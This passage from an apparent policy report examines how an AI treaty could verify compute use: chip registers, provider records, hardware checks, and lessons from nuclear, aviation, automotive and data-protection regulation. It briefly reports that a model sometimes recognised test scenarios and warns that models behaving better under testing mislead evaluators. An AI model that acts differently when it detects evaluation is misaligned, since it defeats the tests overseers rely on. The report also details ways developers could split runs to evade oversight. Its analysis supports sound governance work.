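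The ABACC model is attractive for AI because a rival has the expertise and the motive to inspect closely. But two rivals could agree to overlook each other's violations, which is a good reason to keep a third party involved.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the non-proliferation treaty since 1969. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year to check two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility. These declared areas occupied little more than a quarter of the site, according to IAEA Bulletin (1992). A British minister confirmed in Hansard (1991), the record of Parliament, that the inspectors had reported no significant diversion of the material they were checking. By then, inspectors given much wider powers after the Gulf War had uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme.

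The IAEA's earlier reports could be correct about declared material and still give a badly misleading picture of the country. The agency had the legal right to look further. When governments negotiated the standard agreement, they rejected a proposal to limit inspections to material that a state had reported. For 20 years, however, the agency concentrated on declared plants and assessed them one at a time.

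Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's governing bodies confirmed that the agency must check whether a state's declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1993, the IAEA asked to visit two additional sites in North Korea because its findings did not match the country's first declaration. North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council.

The Model Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, gave inspectors more information about a country's nuclear activities and more routine access to places outside the declared plants. The IAEA also began to assess each country as a whole. If a country has both agreements in force and the IAEA finds no sign of undeclared material or activities, the agency can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can then reduce its checks at some plants, which gives governments a practical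 reason to cooperate.

A state has to accept the protocol separately and can stop applying it, as Iran did in February 2021, according to IAEA (2025). In a transcript published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, an inspector who worked in Iraq doubts that an ordinary treaty could ever grant the access inspectors had there, because Iraq accepted it only under the terms of a ceasefire.

An AI treaty should give the international body, from the start, the right to look for undeclared data centres, because even perfect records from every declared data centre would reveal nothing about an undeclared one.

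### A national register of chips

The AI accounts would begin with a register of advanced chips and the data centres that hold them. Each chip would have a unique number, and its owner would report when it was sold, moved or scrapped. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that such registers need engineering work but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen factories could make chips of the relevant generations in 2023, which makes a register easier to keep. States could start counting chips when they leave the factory, much as full nuclear safeguards begin when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, rather than at the mine.

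The first inventory would be the hardest, because many chips already in use have never been tracked. A government could leave some of them out of its first declaration, and the international body would have no earlier figure to check against. The body could compare the declaration with manufacturers' sales records, but chips may have changed hands several times since the first sale.

Later transfers would be easier to check because two states would record each one. When nuclear material crosses a border, the IAEA ends its safeguards in the exporting state only after the recipient has taken responsibility for the material. The same rule for chips would leave the exporting state responsible until the importing state had registered them. If one state recorded an export of 5,000 chips that the importing state never registered, the international body would know which two governments to ask.

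The body could look for unregistered data centres with customs data, electricity records and satellite images of waste heat. A large site is hard to hide. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, which is more than the average use of 100,000 American homes. But 1,000 chips need only 1.4 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area. The body also couldn't tell from power use whether a computer is training a model or simulating the climate.

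### What a compute provider can see

A register shows where the chips are but not who is using them. Developers often rent chips, so the next set of records has to come from compute providers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose four roles for them:

- As securers, they protect models and data centres from theft and attack.
- As record keepers, they store information about who used how much computing power.
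- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some of what customers claim about their work.
- As enforcers, they refuse or withdraw service when a customer breaks the rules.

Other industries already do similar work for governments. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some, and banks keep records to help prevent money laundering. A compute provider would have to find out who ultimately owns each customer, since a developer could rent chips through several companies with unrelated names.

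Providers already have much of the technical information they need. They bill customers for chip time and can see how many chips a customer has connected and how heavily it uses them. Heim and colleagues think this would probably let providers recognise a large training run and estimate its size without reading the customer's code or data. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, software identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. The tests did not involve customers trying to disguise their work, so the result applies mainly to honest customers.

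Providers cannot currently tell which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. A national authority could therefore learn from compute records that a model was due for testing, but not whether the developer had tested it properly.

Some developers own their data centres or have close ties to the companies that do. Heim and colleagues want the same duties to apply when a company supplies computing power to itself. Otherwise, a developer could avoid reporting by moving its work in-house. Even with that rule, the company keeping the records would have a reason to falsify them, so the national authority would need evidence from elsewhere, such as the electricity supplier's meter readings.

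The American executive order that President Trump revoked had also required providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend such checks to domestic customers, since a dangerous training run could just as easily be domestic. They also warned that developers might move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopted similar rules.

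### Adding up a divided training run

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 can achieve in a large training run. A developer with 100,000 of these chips performs 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reaches 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

If the developer divides the run equally among data centres in four states, each national authority sees only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That is below the threshold of 10^26, so none of them has reason to require a test. Even if all four are honest and competent, only a body that adds their reports together can see that the run has reached the threshold.

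This works only if states report runs well below the threshold for testing. The table shows what each state would see if the developer spread the same 29-day run more widely.

| Number of states | FLOP in each state | Chips in each state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^26 | 100,000 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25,000 |
| 10 | 10^25 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10^24 | 1,000 |

If states reported every run of 10^25 FLOP or more, the four-way split would show up, but a developer could avoid reporting by splitting the run across 11 states. With a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, it would need more than 100 states. The developer could still split the run among many accounts within a single state, so each authority has to add up a customer's use across all of that customer's providers before applying the threshold. Ansari describes a RAND calculation in which the developers of BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10^23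 FLOP, could in theory have hidden the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP.

Providers can help without reading customers' data. In a scheme by Egan and Heim, which Ansari summarises, each provider would keep a running total of a customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the threshold. At the speed assumed here, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours. The national authority would combine the totals from its providers, and the international body would combine those from the states. Providers and states would all have to identify customers in the same way, or the body could not tell that several jobs belonged to one developer.

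A developer could also split the run over time by training for a week, saving the model and continuing a month later through another account. The IAEA plans for a similar trick it calls protracted diversion, in which a state removes small amounts of nuclear material until they add up to a significant quantity. An AI treaty would need to count all the computation that had gone into a model, including its earlier versions, instead of restarting the count with each job.

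The register provides a second check by showing how much computation a country's chips could have performed. In a year, 100,000 chips could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP is 8 percent of that, so the body cannot rule out a hidden run if the records leave 8 percent of the chip time unexplained. With a million chips, the same run would be less than 1 percent of the total, and ordinary gaps for repairs and idle time could conceal it. The countries with the most chips would therefore need the most accurate records. The same problem arises at large nuclear plants. In a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1 percent error amounts to ten significant quantities.

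The accounts also have to arrive quickly. Quarterly reports could reach the body two months after a 29-day run had finished, and a developer with a million chips could complete the same run in three days. Developers using the largest data centres would have to give notice before they started training, because the body would otherwise mostly find out about models that already existed. Providers would have to update their totals for these data centres at least weekly.

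### Which hardware checks are ready?

All these reports could be false, so the body would want evidence from the chips. Ansari assessed 20 hardware-related ways to monitor, verify or control computing power. Those that would be most useful for checking compliance with a treaty are mostly the least developed. The table gives his ratings for eight of them.

| Check | What it could show | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
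|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' usage records | How many chip-hours each customer used | Available now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is running a large number of chips | Available now for rough estimates | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| Physical inspection | Whether the registered chips are really there | Available now | Needs many staff and cannot be continuous |
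| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a chip is | Near term | Special equipment might fool them |
| Metering on the chip | How much computation the chip performed | Needs research and development | The owner can tamper with the chip |
| Records that prove how a developer trained a model | Whether its account of the training is true | Needs research and development | No efficient and provably secure method yet |
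| Remote off-switches | Nothing, but they could stop unauthorised work | Needs research and development | Chip-importing states may refuse them |
| Joint approval by several governments before a run can start | Whether all of them agreed | Speculative | No prototype |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, which is very cheap for a treaty of this kind. However, the method gives only a rough position, and the owner has to keep the chip connected.

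Belfield describes a way to detect hidden training. An auditor sends challenges to randomly chosen chips, and if a chip fails to respond in time, it may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

A meter on the chip would be more useful because it could count the computation directly. The H100 already has performance counters, but its designers meant them for finding faults, not for catching an owner who cheats. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, which would then take another four years to become widespread enough. Even if the companies had started in April 2026, the meters would be widespread enough in late 2031 at the earliest. A treaty that took effect before then would have to rely on records and inspections.

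For proof of training, the developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, along with a record of the data used at each stage. An inspector could then repeat a few short stretches of the training and check whether the results matched. In one version, the chips would store digital fingerprints of the saved copies, and inspectors would examine a sample of the chips. Developers would probably not let foreign inspectors take their models away, so the checks would need a computer that both sides trusted.

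How secure the hardware has to be depends on who is trying to cheat. A company that wants to save money on licences will probably attack the software, and existing protections can make that expensive. A government could open up chips in a specialised laboratory, but doing this to thousands of them would be impractical. Ansari is more concerned that a state might insert a hidden flaw while the chips are being designed or made. He argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that an inspector can find. The IAEA uses seals in much the same way, to show inspectors whether a container has been opened rather than to stop a government from opening it.

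### Where chips differ from uranium

Chips are easier to move than a nuclear plant, and smugglers already trade in them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the US Department of Justice had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips in about seven months. If the chips cost $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips. At the speed assumed above, those chips would take about 18 months to perform 10^26 FLOP. One such network is therefore a modest threat to a high threshold, but the threat would be serious if ten supplied the same buyer.

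Computing power is also concentrated in a few countries. Gomes cites figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that put about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance in the United States and about 15 percent in China. Most of the accounting would take place in these two countries, and registers elsewhere would mainly show where chips had leaked. This could change if developers learn to train frontier models across many distant sites. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) using computers on different continents linked by ordinary internet connections. Ansari reports that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. If they can, power monitoring and satellite images will become much less useful.

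The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, so the IAEA can use the same significant quantity for decades. A compute threshold, however, becomes outdated as developers find more efficient methods, and some of those methods let them avoid it. For example, a developer could train a large "teacher" model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the threshold. This would show up in the accounts only if the treaty covered unreleased models or counted the teacher's computation towards the smaller model's total.

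Developers also now use a large amount of computing power to run models after training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and the former American order do not count this computation. A model can solve harder problems without more training if it works through them at length or tries them many times. In his illustration, an ability that would normally require 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the developer used enough computing power to run the model. The body could not tell from a register or a meter how dangerous that use was.

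Training is also becoming harder to tell from use. In some modern training methods, a model produces huge numbers of answers and learns from the best ones, so the chips spend much of their time doing the same work as when they serve customers. A developer could conceal such a run by labelling it as customer traffic. The provider might notice that few outside users were connected, but if the developer was its own provider, the authority would have to check this itself.

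Compute providers' customers include hospitals, banks and governments, which won't want a foreign organisation to know what they are working on. The nuclear agreements offer a sensible precedent. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must protect commercial secrets, and can examine particularly sensitive designs on the state's own premises without taking copies. An AI body could receive a developer's identity and how many chip-hours it used, while the detailed logs stayed with the national authority. Even these totals would be commercially valuable, since a rival who saw them could work out that a new model was coming. Data protection law might also restrict their transfer between countries. Monitoring individual questions to a model would be far more intrusive than monitoring training runs, and fewer governments would accept it.

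Armed forces would probably get an exemption. The nuclear agreements let a state withdraw material from safeguards for military uses that the treaty allows, such as fuel for submarines. The state must tell the IAEA the amount and composition of the material, but need not reveal classified details. Under a similar rule for AI, a government would report how many chips its armed forces held, but not how they used them. Armed forces with 100,000 chips could complete an undisclosed training run of 10^26 FLOP every month.

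## Why do national authorities fail?

Good records of AI computing power are of little use if the national authority that receives them misreads them or takes years to act. Authorities in other industries have failed for at least five reasons. Some states compete for business by being lenient. Some regulators rely too heavily on the firms they regulate, and some accept foreign approvals without checking them. Sometimes one country's authority holds up everyone else, or an authority has too few staff. Failures usually have several of these causes.

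### Ship registries that compete for customers

A ship is subject to the law of the state that registers it, and that state must inspect the ship and enforce international safety rules on board. Owners can usually choose where to register. Open registries accept ships with foreign owners and earn fees from them, and critics call their flags "flags of convenience". Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, but only 562 flew the Greek flag, according to To Vima. The five largest registries, which include Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, hold 58 percent of the world fleet's carrying capacity (UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026)).

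A registry that becomes stricter may lose customers to a more lenient one, so each has a reason to go easy on shipowners. The results show up in port inspections by European countries and Canada, which detain visiting ships with serious faults under an agreement called the Paris MoU. The table uses figures for 2023 to 2025 from the Paris MoU's *Black List* (2026) and *White List* (2026).

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Detention rate |
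|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1,742 | 23 | 1.3% |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23% |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 29% |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 32% |

Inspectors detained Cameroon's ships about 24 times as often as Norway's. Part of this gap arises because owners of old, badly maintained ships look for undemanding flags. But the Bahamas and Malta also run open registries, and their detention rates are much closer to Norway's. Liberia, the largest registry, is on the white lists for both Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, according to Lloyd's List. Competition for customers therefore doesn't make every registry lax. A bad record brings a registry's customers more port inspections, so large registries have a reputation to protect, and the worst results come from small registries with less to lose.

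A sudden movement of ships into such registries is an early sign of trouble. Lloyd's List describes this in the "shadow fleet", which carries cargo in breach of sanctions. As Panama removes these ships from its register, others in the fleet are moving to small and often fake registries, so one state's stricter policy shifts some of the problem elsewhere.

Attempts to reform registration itself have achieved little. The Law of the Sea Convention requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state without defining one. A 1986 UN treaty was meant to define the term, but it never entered into force because too few states ratified it. The International Maritime Organization is now preparing non-mandatory guidelines on registration, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). Port inspections have put more pressure on bad registries, but have not eliminated them. The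 overall detention rate was 4.25 percent in 2022, 3.81 percent in 2023 and 4.03 percent in 2024 (Paris MoU (2025)), and the ranking of flags hardly changed in 2025.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and regulators who relied on Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered flight control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft in March 2017.

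The FAA lets Boeing employees make many approvals on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, an automated flight control function, to judge Boeing's work independently. It also found that delegating work in this way, as most aviation authorities do, does not in itself compromise safety.

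Boeing designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive. It did not update some of the certification documents to match. Separate groups within the FAA each received only part of the information about the system, so nobody there saw its full significance. Someone also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training could not assess what pilots needed to learn. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had too few specialists, and some had little experience of key parts of the aircraft. The reviewers also heard that Boeing employees who made approvals on the FAA's behalf faced undue pressure.

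*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a harsher report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, attributes the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. If it had, the rules were inadequate. The technical reviewers also accepted that possibility, writing that compliance with every rule does not ensure safety when complex systems interact in ways nobody foresaw.

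The error then spread to Europe. Under a 2008 agreement between the EU and the United States, the manufacturer's home authority certifies a new design and the other side validates it, with less checking than a full certification. The congressional auditor GAO describes this as a way to streamline the work. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) examined the main novelties that others had pointed out to it, such as the new engines and cockpit displays. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), nobody had adequately highlighted MCAS as new or critical. EASA depended on Boeing and the FAA to know where to look, and it validated the aircraft the same month the FAA certified it.

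In 2015, before the crashes, the US Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the FAA had no effective way of deciding how many staff it needed to oversee delegated approvals. Patrick Ky, then director of the European regulator EASA, later said that his agency had been steadily reducing its involvement in projects the FAA had approved (Air Freight News' *Europe pledges full scrutiny of US jets as Max sign off nears*). After the second crash, China grounded the 737 Max on 11 March 2019 and EASA did so on 12 March, but the FAA, which should have known the aircraft best, waited until 13 March.

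EASA then made its own assessment, which took around 20 experts around 20 months. They found a wiring risk, separate from the original MCAS fault, that the first certification should have eliminated. EASA has since promised closer scrutiny of American designs, which has caused some friction. Steve Dickson, then head of the FAA, assured members of Congress that he was working to keep European checks consistent with the 2008 agreement, according to AIN's *Dickson* (2021).

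In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over their employees who act on its behalf. These reforms dealt mainly with how designs are approved. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts. The FAA's new head told senators that the agency had been too hands-off in overseeing Boeing's production.

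### Diesel cars that passed only in the laboratory

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. The cars controlled their emissions properly during the test but polluted far more on the road. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, most of them in Europe, where the law had banned such software since 2007.

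Car manufacturers could choose which EU country's authority to ask for a type approval, and every other member state then had to accept it. Manufacturers also paid the laboratories that ran the tests. No EU body checked the authorities' work, and a country that found a problem with a car approved elsewhere could do little about it alone. In 2016, for example, German officials found that the emission controls on a Fiat model weakened after 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test, which lasted about 20. Italy, which had approved the car, rejected the accusation, so Germany had to ask the European Commission to mediate.

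The European Commission's own research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted two to four times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. A European Parliament inquiry concluded in 2017 that the Commission and national governments had known about the gap for years and done too little. The evidence against Volkswagen came from the United States, where researchers at West Virginia University drove its cars with portable measuring equipment. American regulators, who were not bound by European approvals, followed up on the results.

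The EU changed its approval law in 2018, and the changes took effect in September 2020. Each country must now test at least one vehicle on the market for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, and national authorities review one another. The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. New diesel cars now emit much less on the road, probably mostly because of a separate reform. In 2017 the EU introduced a road test, so a car can no longer win approval by performing well only in a laboratory.

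### Ireland and the one-stop-shop

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) created a different weakness. Since 2018, a company that operates across the EU has dealt mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main European establishment. This "one-stop-shop" saves the company from answering to 27 regulators. But Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so a German or Spanish complaint about one of them usually depends on the Irish Data Protection Commission. This bottleneck was predictable, because large technology companies already had their European headquarters in Dublin before the law took effect.

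The lead authority must show its draft decisions to the other authorities concerned. If they object and the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, makes a decision that binds the lead authority.

WhatsApp was an early test of this procedure. In December 2018, Ireland's Data Protection Commission began investigating whether the company had told people clearly enough how it used their data. Two years later it proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million, according to the Hunton Privacy Blog's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* (2021). Eight other authorities objected. The commission referred the dispute to the board on 3 June 2021, and on 28 July the board instructed it to reassess and increase the fine, according to the commission's *Summary of Decision* (2022). The commission then fined WhatsApp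 €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed.

The board needed eight weeks for a case that had already taken two and a half years. Other countries' authorities could correct a weak decision quickly, but only after the host state's authority had issued it.

WhatsApp challenged the board's decision in court. In February 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that the company was entitled to do so because the decision was of "direct concern" to it. The case now returns to a lower court for a ruling on the merits, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR* (2026). WhatsApp had complained about an "unelected authority" whose decisions affect businesses directly, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). If an international body that acts through states gives a national authority instructions that leave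 it little choice, a court may likewise allow the affected company to sue the body itself. An AI treaty would have to name a court for such suits or rule them out.

One of the Irish data protection regulator's many critics, a campaign group called the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, calculated in 2023 that the European Data Protection Board had overruled the regulator in three-quarters of its decisions in major EU cases. Helen Dixon, who led the regulator until 2024, argued that the largest cases raised new legal questions and that a rushed decision would not survive an appeal. The regulator has still fined companies more than any other European data protection authority, over €4 billion in total by the end of 2025.

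That total is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ireland supervises the richest companies and the board forced some of the largest fines. The biggest was €1.2 billion against Meta in 2023, for an infringement that the Irish regulator had proposed not to fine. The argument about appeals is reasonable and explains some of the delay, but not why the proposed penalties were so low. The regulator's recent decisions are a better defence. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in 2024 and TikTok €530 million in 2025, and no other authority objected to either draft decision.

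Ireland relies heavily on tax from these companies, but nobody has shown that its government told the regulator to be lenient. The arrangement would be fragile even without that conflict of interest, because one authority's backlog delays enforcement for the whole EU.

The EU has now set deadlines for these cases. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* attributes much of the delay to differences between national procedures, which the new regulation harmonises. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft, and up to 12 more in complex cases. The rules cover cases opened after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*, so there are no results yet. The WhatsApp draft took about 24 months and might have met the extended deadline, but a deadline would not have raised the proposed fine.

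### Too few inspectors in Gujarat

An authority can be honest and independent and still have too few people. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat inspected factories less often than its own rules required, a shortfall that was easy to spot by counting inspections. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to find out what more inspections would achieve. They raised inspections to the required minimum at randomly chosen factories and compared these with factories that the regulator inspected as before.

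The regulator was more than twice as likely to inspect the plants in the first group, and more than twice as likely to cite them for breaking pollution standards. But it was no more likely to find extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit, or to impose expensive penalties. The plants complied only slightly more often, and their average pollution did not fall significantly.

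The economists concluded that the regulator had already been sending its few inspectors to the plants it most suspected, so the extra visits mostly reached less serious offenders. They estimated that inspections of plants the regulator chose itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. Factory pollution in one Indian state is very different from frontier AI, but the experiment is a good reason not to judge an authority by how many tests it runs. Extra staff help most if they can find the worst offenders and the authority is willing to punish those offenders.

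### Which causes would frontier AI share?

All five could affect a national AI authority, though some are much closer than others.

| Cause | How it could appear in frontier AI | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Competition in leniency | A state attracts data centres by asking few questions | Training moves to states that have just relaxed their rules |
| Reliance on the firm | Testers see only the versions and abilities that the developer shows them | The authority rarely finds a fault that the developer has not reported |
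| Recognition without checks | Every state accepts one institute's result and nobody repeats the test | A model behaves differently in ordinary use than in tests |
| Bottleneck in the host state | Other states wait for one authority to act | Investigations last longer than the models they concern |
| Lack of capacity | There are too few evaluators for the number of new models | The authority shortens or skips tests to meet release dates |

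The Irish case is the closest match to frontier AI, because a few developers in a few host states build most frontier models. An AI treaty that copied the one-stop-shop would make other countries depend on American and Chinese authorities, as Germany and Spain depend on Dublin. This dependence would be worse for AI, because developers can release several generations of models in the 33 months that the WhatsApp investigation took from opening to fine. Ireland also had to obey a majority of its neighbours, under a court whose rulings it accepts, whereas neither the United States nor China has agreed to anything similar for AI. The EU avoided this dependence for general-purpose models by having the Commission supervise them.

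The Boeing case shows that oversight can fail even if the host state's authority acts promptly. AI evaluators are scarce, and they usually depend on developers for access to models, as British officials found in 2026 when Anthropic stopped them from reviewing one. A developer can also give a model new tools or more computing power after the tests, much as Boeing changed MCAS, and the earlier results would then no longer describe the model in use. Foreign institutes would also face EASA's difficulty, because they would concentrate on whatever the developer and its home authority had told them was new.

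Independent checking also takes a lot of expert work. If EASA's 20 experts worked full time for 20 months, their review of one aircraft, which airlines had already stopped flying, took about 33 years of work. An AI authority would have to examine a model in weeks while its developer waited to release it. It would also have less evidence when something went wrong. Plane crash investigators have wreckage and flight recorders, but a model's dangerous ability may leave no trace until someone uses it.

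If governments start accepting one another's AI tests, the diesel problem could return even if developers and authorities are honest. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes recognised test scenarios as tests. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the result will be misleading. States that accept foreign results would be wise to repeat some of the tests and to examine how models behave after release.

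Shipping is the case least similar to frontier AI for now. An owner can change a ship's flag with some paperwork, while a frontier developer would have to move its researchers and find new supplies of chips and electricity. Compute providers have more freedom, because they can compare countries' rules before deciding where to build. A developer may also get weaker rules just by threatening to leave.

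Many national authorities will lack capacity, but this matters most in countries that host developers or large data centres. Authorities there would have an easier job of monitoring than Gujarat's inspectors, because they would have only a handful of frontier developers to watch. But they would find it harder to impose penalties, since a company that the government regards as a national asset could lose billions of dollars if they stopped a release.

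## How can the body check a national authority?

The authorities that approved the Boeing 737 MAX and Volkswagen's diesel cars had laws, offices and trained staff, so a reviewer who read only their laws and procedures could easily have missed their failings. An international AI body would have to find out how an authority performs in practice. It could ask the state to report on itself, send officials from other member states (peer review), or send trained auditors who ask every state the same questions.

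Self-reports are the easiest method, since a ministry can fill in a questionnaire without letting foreigners in, but they are also the least reliable. World Health Organization (WHO) rules require countries to maintain laboratories, disease surveillance and other defences against epidemics, and for years the WHO relied on governments' annual accounts of their own progress. In 2014 a committee reviewing the rules recommended adding peer review and voluntary outside evaluation. The WHO launched its Joint External Evaluation in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa had exposed how weak some countries' defences were. In these evaluations, foreign and local experts score a country together.

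An AI body should still ask for self-reports, because they give reviewers specific claims to check.

### How ICAO audits aviation authorities

ICAO began auditing its members' safety oversight in 1999, after a rise in accidents during the late 1980s and 1990s. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 of its 193 member states, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Its auditors look for eight "critical elements" of an oversight system. The table gives the average score for each element and a possible equivalent for an AI authority.

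| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Equivalent for an AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary legislation | 73.9% | 78.3% | A statute that requires testing and gives officials access to models |
| Specific regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% | Thresholds, test protocols and security levels in force |
| State system and functions | 60.8% | 72.6% | A funded authority with rules on conflicts of interest |
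| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% | Evaluators with up-to-date training |
| Guidance, tools and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% | Test software, computing power and written procedures |
| Licensing and approval | 69.4% | 74.0% | Checks before training or release |
| Surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% | Checks on models after release |
| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% | Deadlines, orders and penalties that the authority enforces |

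To score a state, auditors work through a list of protocol questions, each tied to one critical element and one subject, such as pilot licensing or airworthiness. The edition they used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. If the auditors cannot get enough evidence that a state complies, they mark the question "not satisfactory" and issue a finding, which stays open until ICAO verifies that the state has fixed the problem.

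The state's "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. If all 790 apply and 711 answers are satisfactory, the score is 90 percent, whether the 79 failures concern training records or the power to ground an unsafe airline. ICAO has partly corrected for this equal weighting by adding separate scores for the most urgent questions and for the last three elements in the table.

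Across 159 states, the average score rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024. Scores on the first five elements, which mostly concern laws, organisation, staff and guidance, rose by an average of 9.6 points. Scores on the last three, which concern the authority's daily work, rose by only 3.7. Governments have evidently found it easier to set up an authority than to make it inspect companies and punish them.

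An individual state's score can also change a lot between audits. In the latest audit, the score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO regards the overall gain of about five points as a sign that the programme works. Even if changes to the questions explain some of the movement, an old score is a poor guide to an authority's present condition.

Some problems are too urgent to wait for a state's next score. ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" when a state lets a company that does not meet the minimum requirements keep using its licence or approval, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. Thailand received one in 2015, after an audit that January. It had satisfied only 21 of 100 criteria, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. ICAO removed the warning in October 2017, after Thailand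 reassessed its airlines and issued them new certificates. An AI body could issue a similar warning about an authority that let a developer release a model that had failed a required test.

ICAO's audit programme has too few auditors for its workload. In December 2024 it had 114 on its roster, many of them specialists nominated or lent by national authorities. It carried out about 40 full audits in three years. At that pace, auditing every member once would take more than 14 years, so the programme chooses states partly by risk. States also asked to postpone ten of its planned activities during those three years. ICAO can check some corrections without a visit, mainly changes to laws, policies and written procedures.

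Publishing the audit questions also encourages authorities to prepare for the audit instead of the job. In air navigation, ICAO found that authorities often wrote guidance for inspectors that mirrored the protocol questions without making clear what to verify or how. An AI authority could likewise write a procedure for every question on the body's list without having any staff who can test a model.

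### Why the FATF gives two sets of ratings

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rates a country's laws separately from their results. Its evaluators give 40 ratings for technical compliance, one for each of its Recommendations on money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. These ratings cover laws, institutions and official powers. The evaluators give another 11 ratings for effectiveness, based on outcomes such as whether supervisors oversee banks properly and whether the state confiscates the proceeds of crime.

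Earlier evaluations gave each recommendation only one rating, so a well-drafted law could make up for poor enforcement. The 2013 methodology introduced the separate effectiveness ratings. According to its successor (FATF, 2022), they are meant to focus evaluations on outcomes, reveal weaknesses across the whole system and help countries decide what to fix first.

The FATF (2022) reported that 76 percent of technical ratings across 120 jurisdictions were satisfactory, but only 21 percent of effectiveness ratings were. Only 10 percent of countries supervised banks and other businesses effectively. About half had adequate rules for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9 percent applied them effectively. The FATF concluded that many countries still took a "tick box" approach.

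The overall gap between technical and effectiveness ratings comes partly from how the FATF counted. It updated technical ratings when countries passed new laws after their evaluations, but took effectiveness ratings from the original reports. These updates raised the share of satisfactory ratings for the recommendation on assessing risk from just over 50 percent to 75 percent. Comparing the two kinds of ratings at the time of each evaluation would therefore show a smaller gap, though probably still a wide one.

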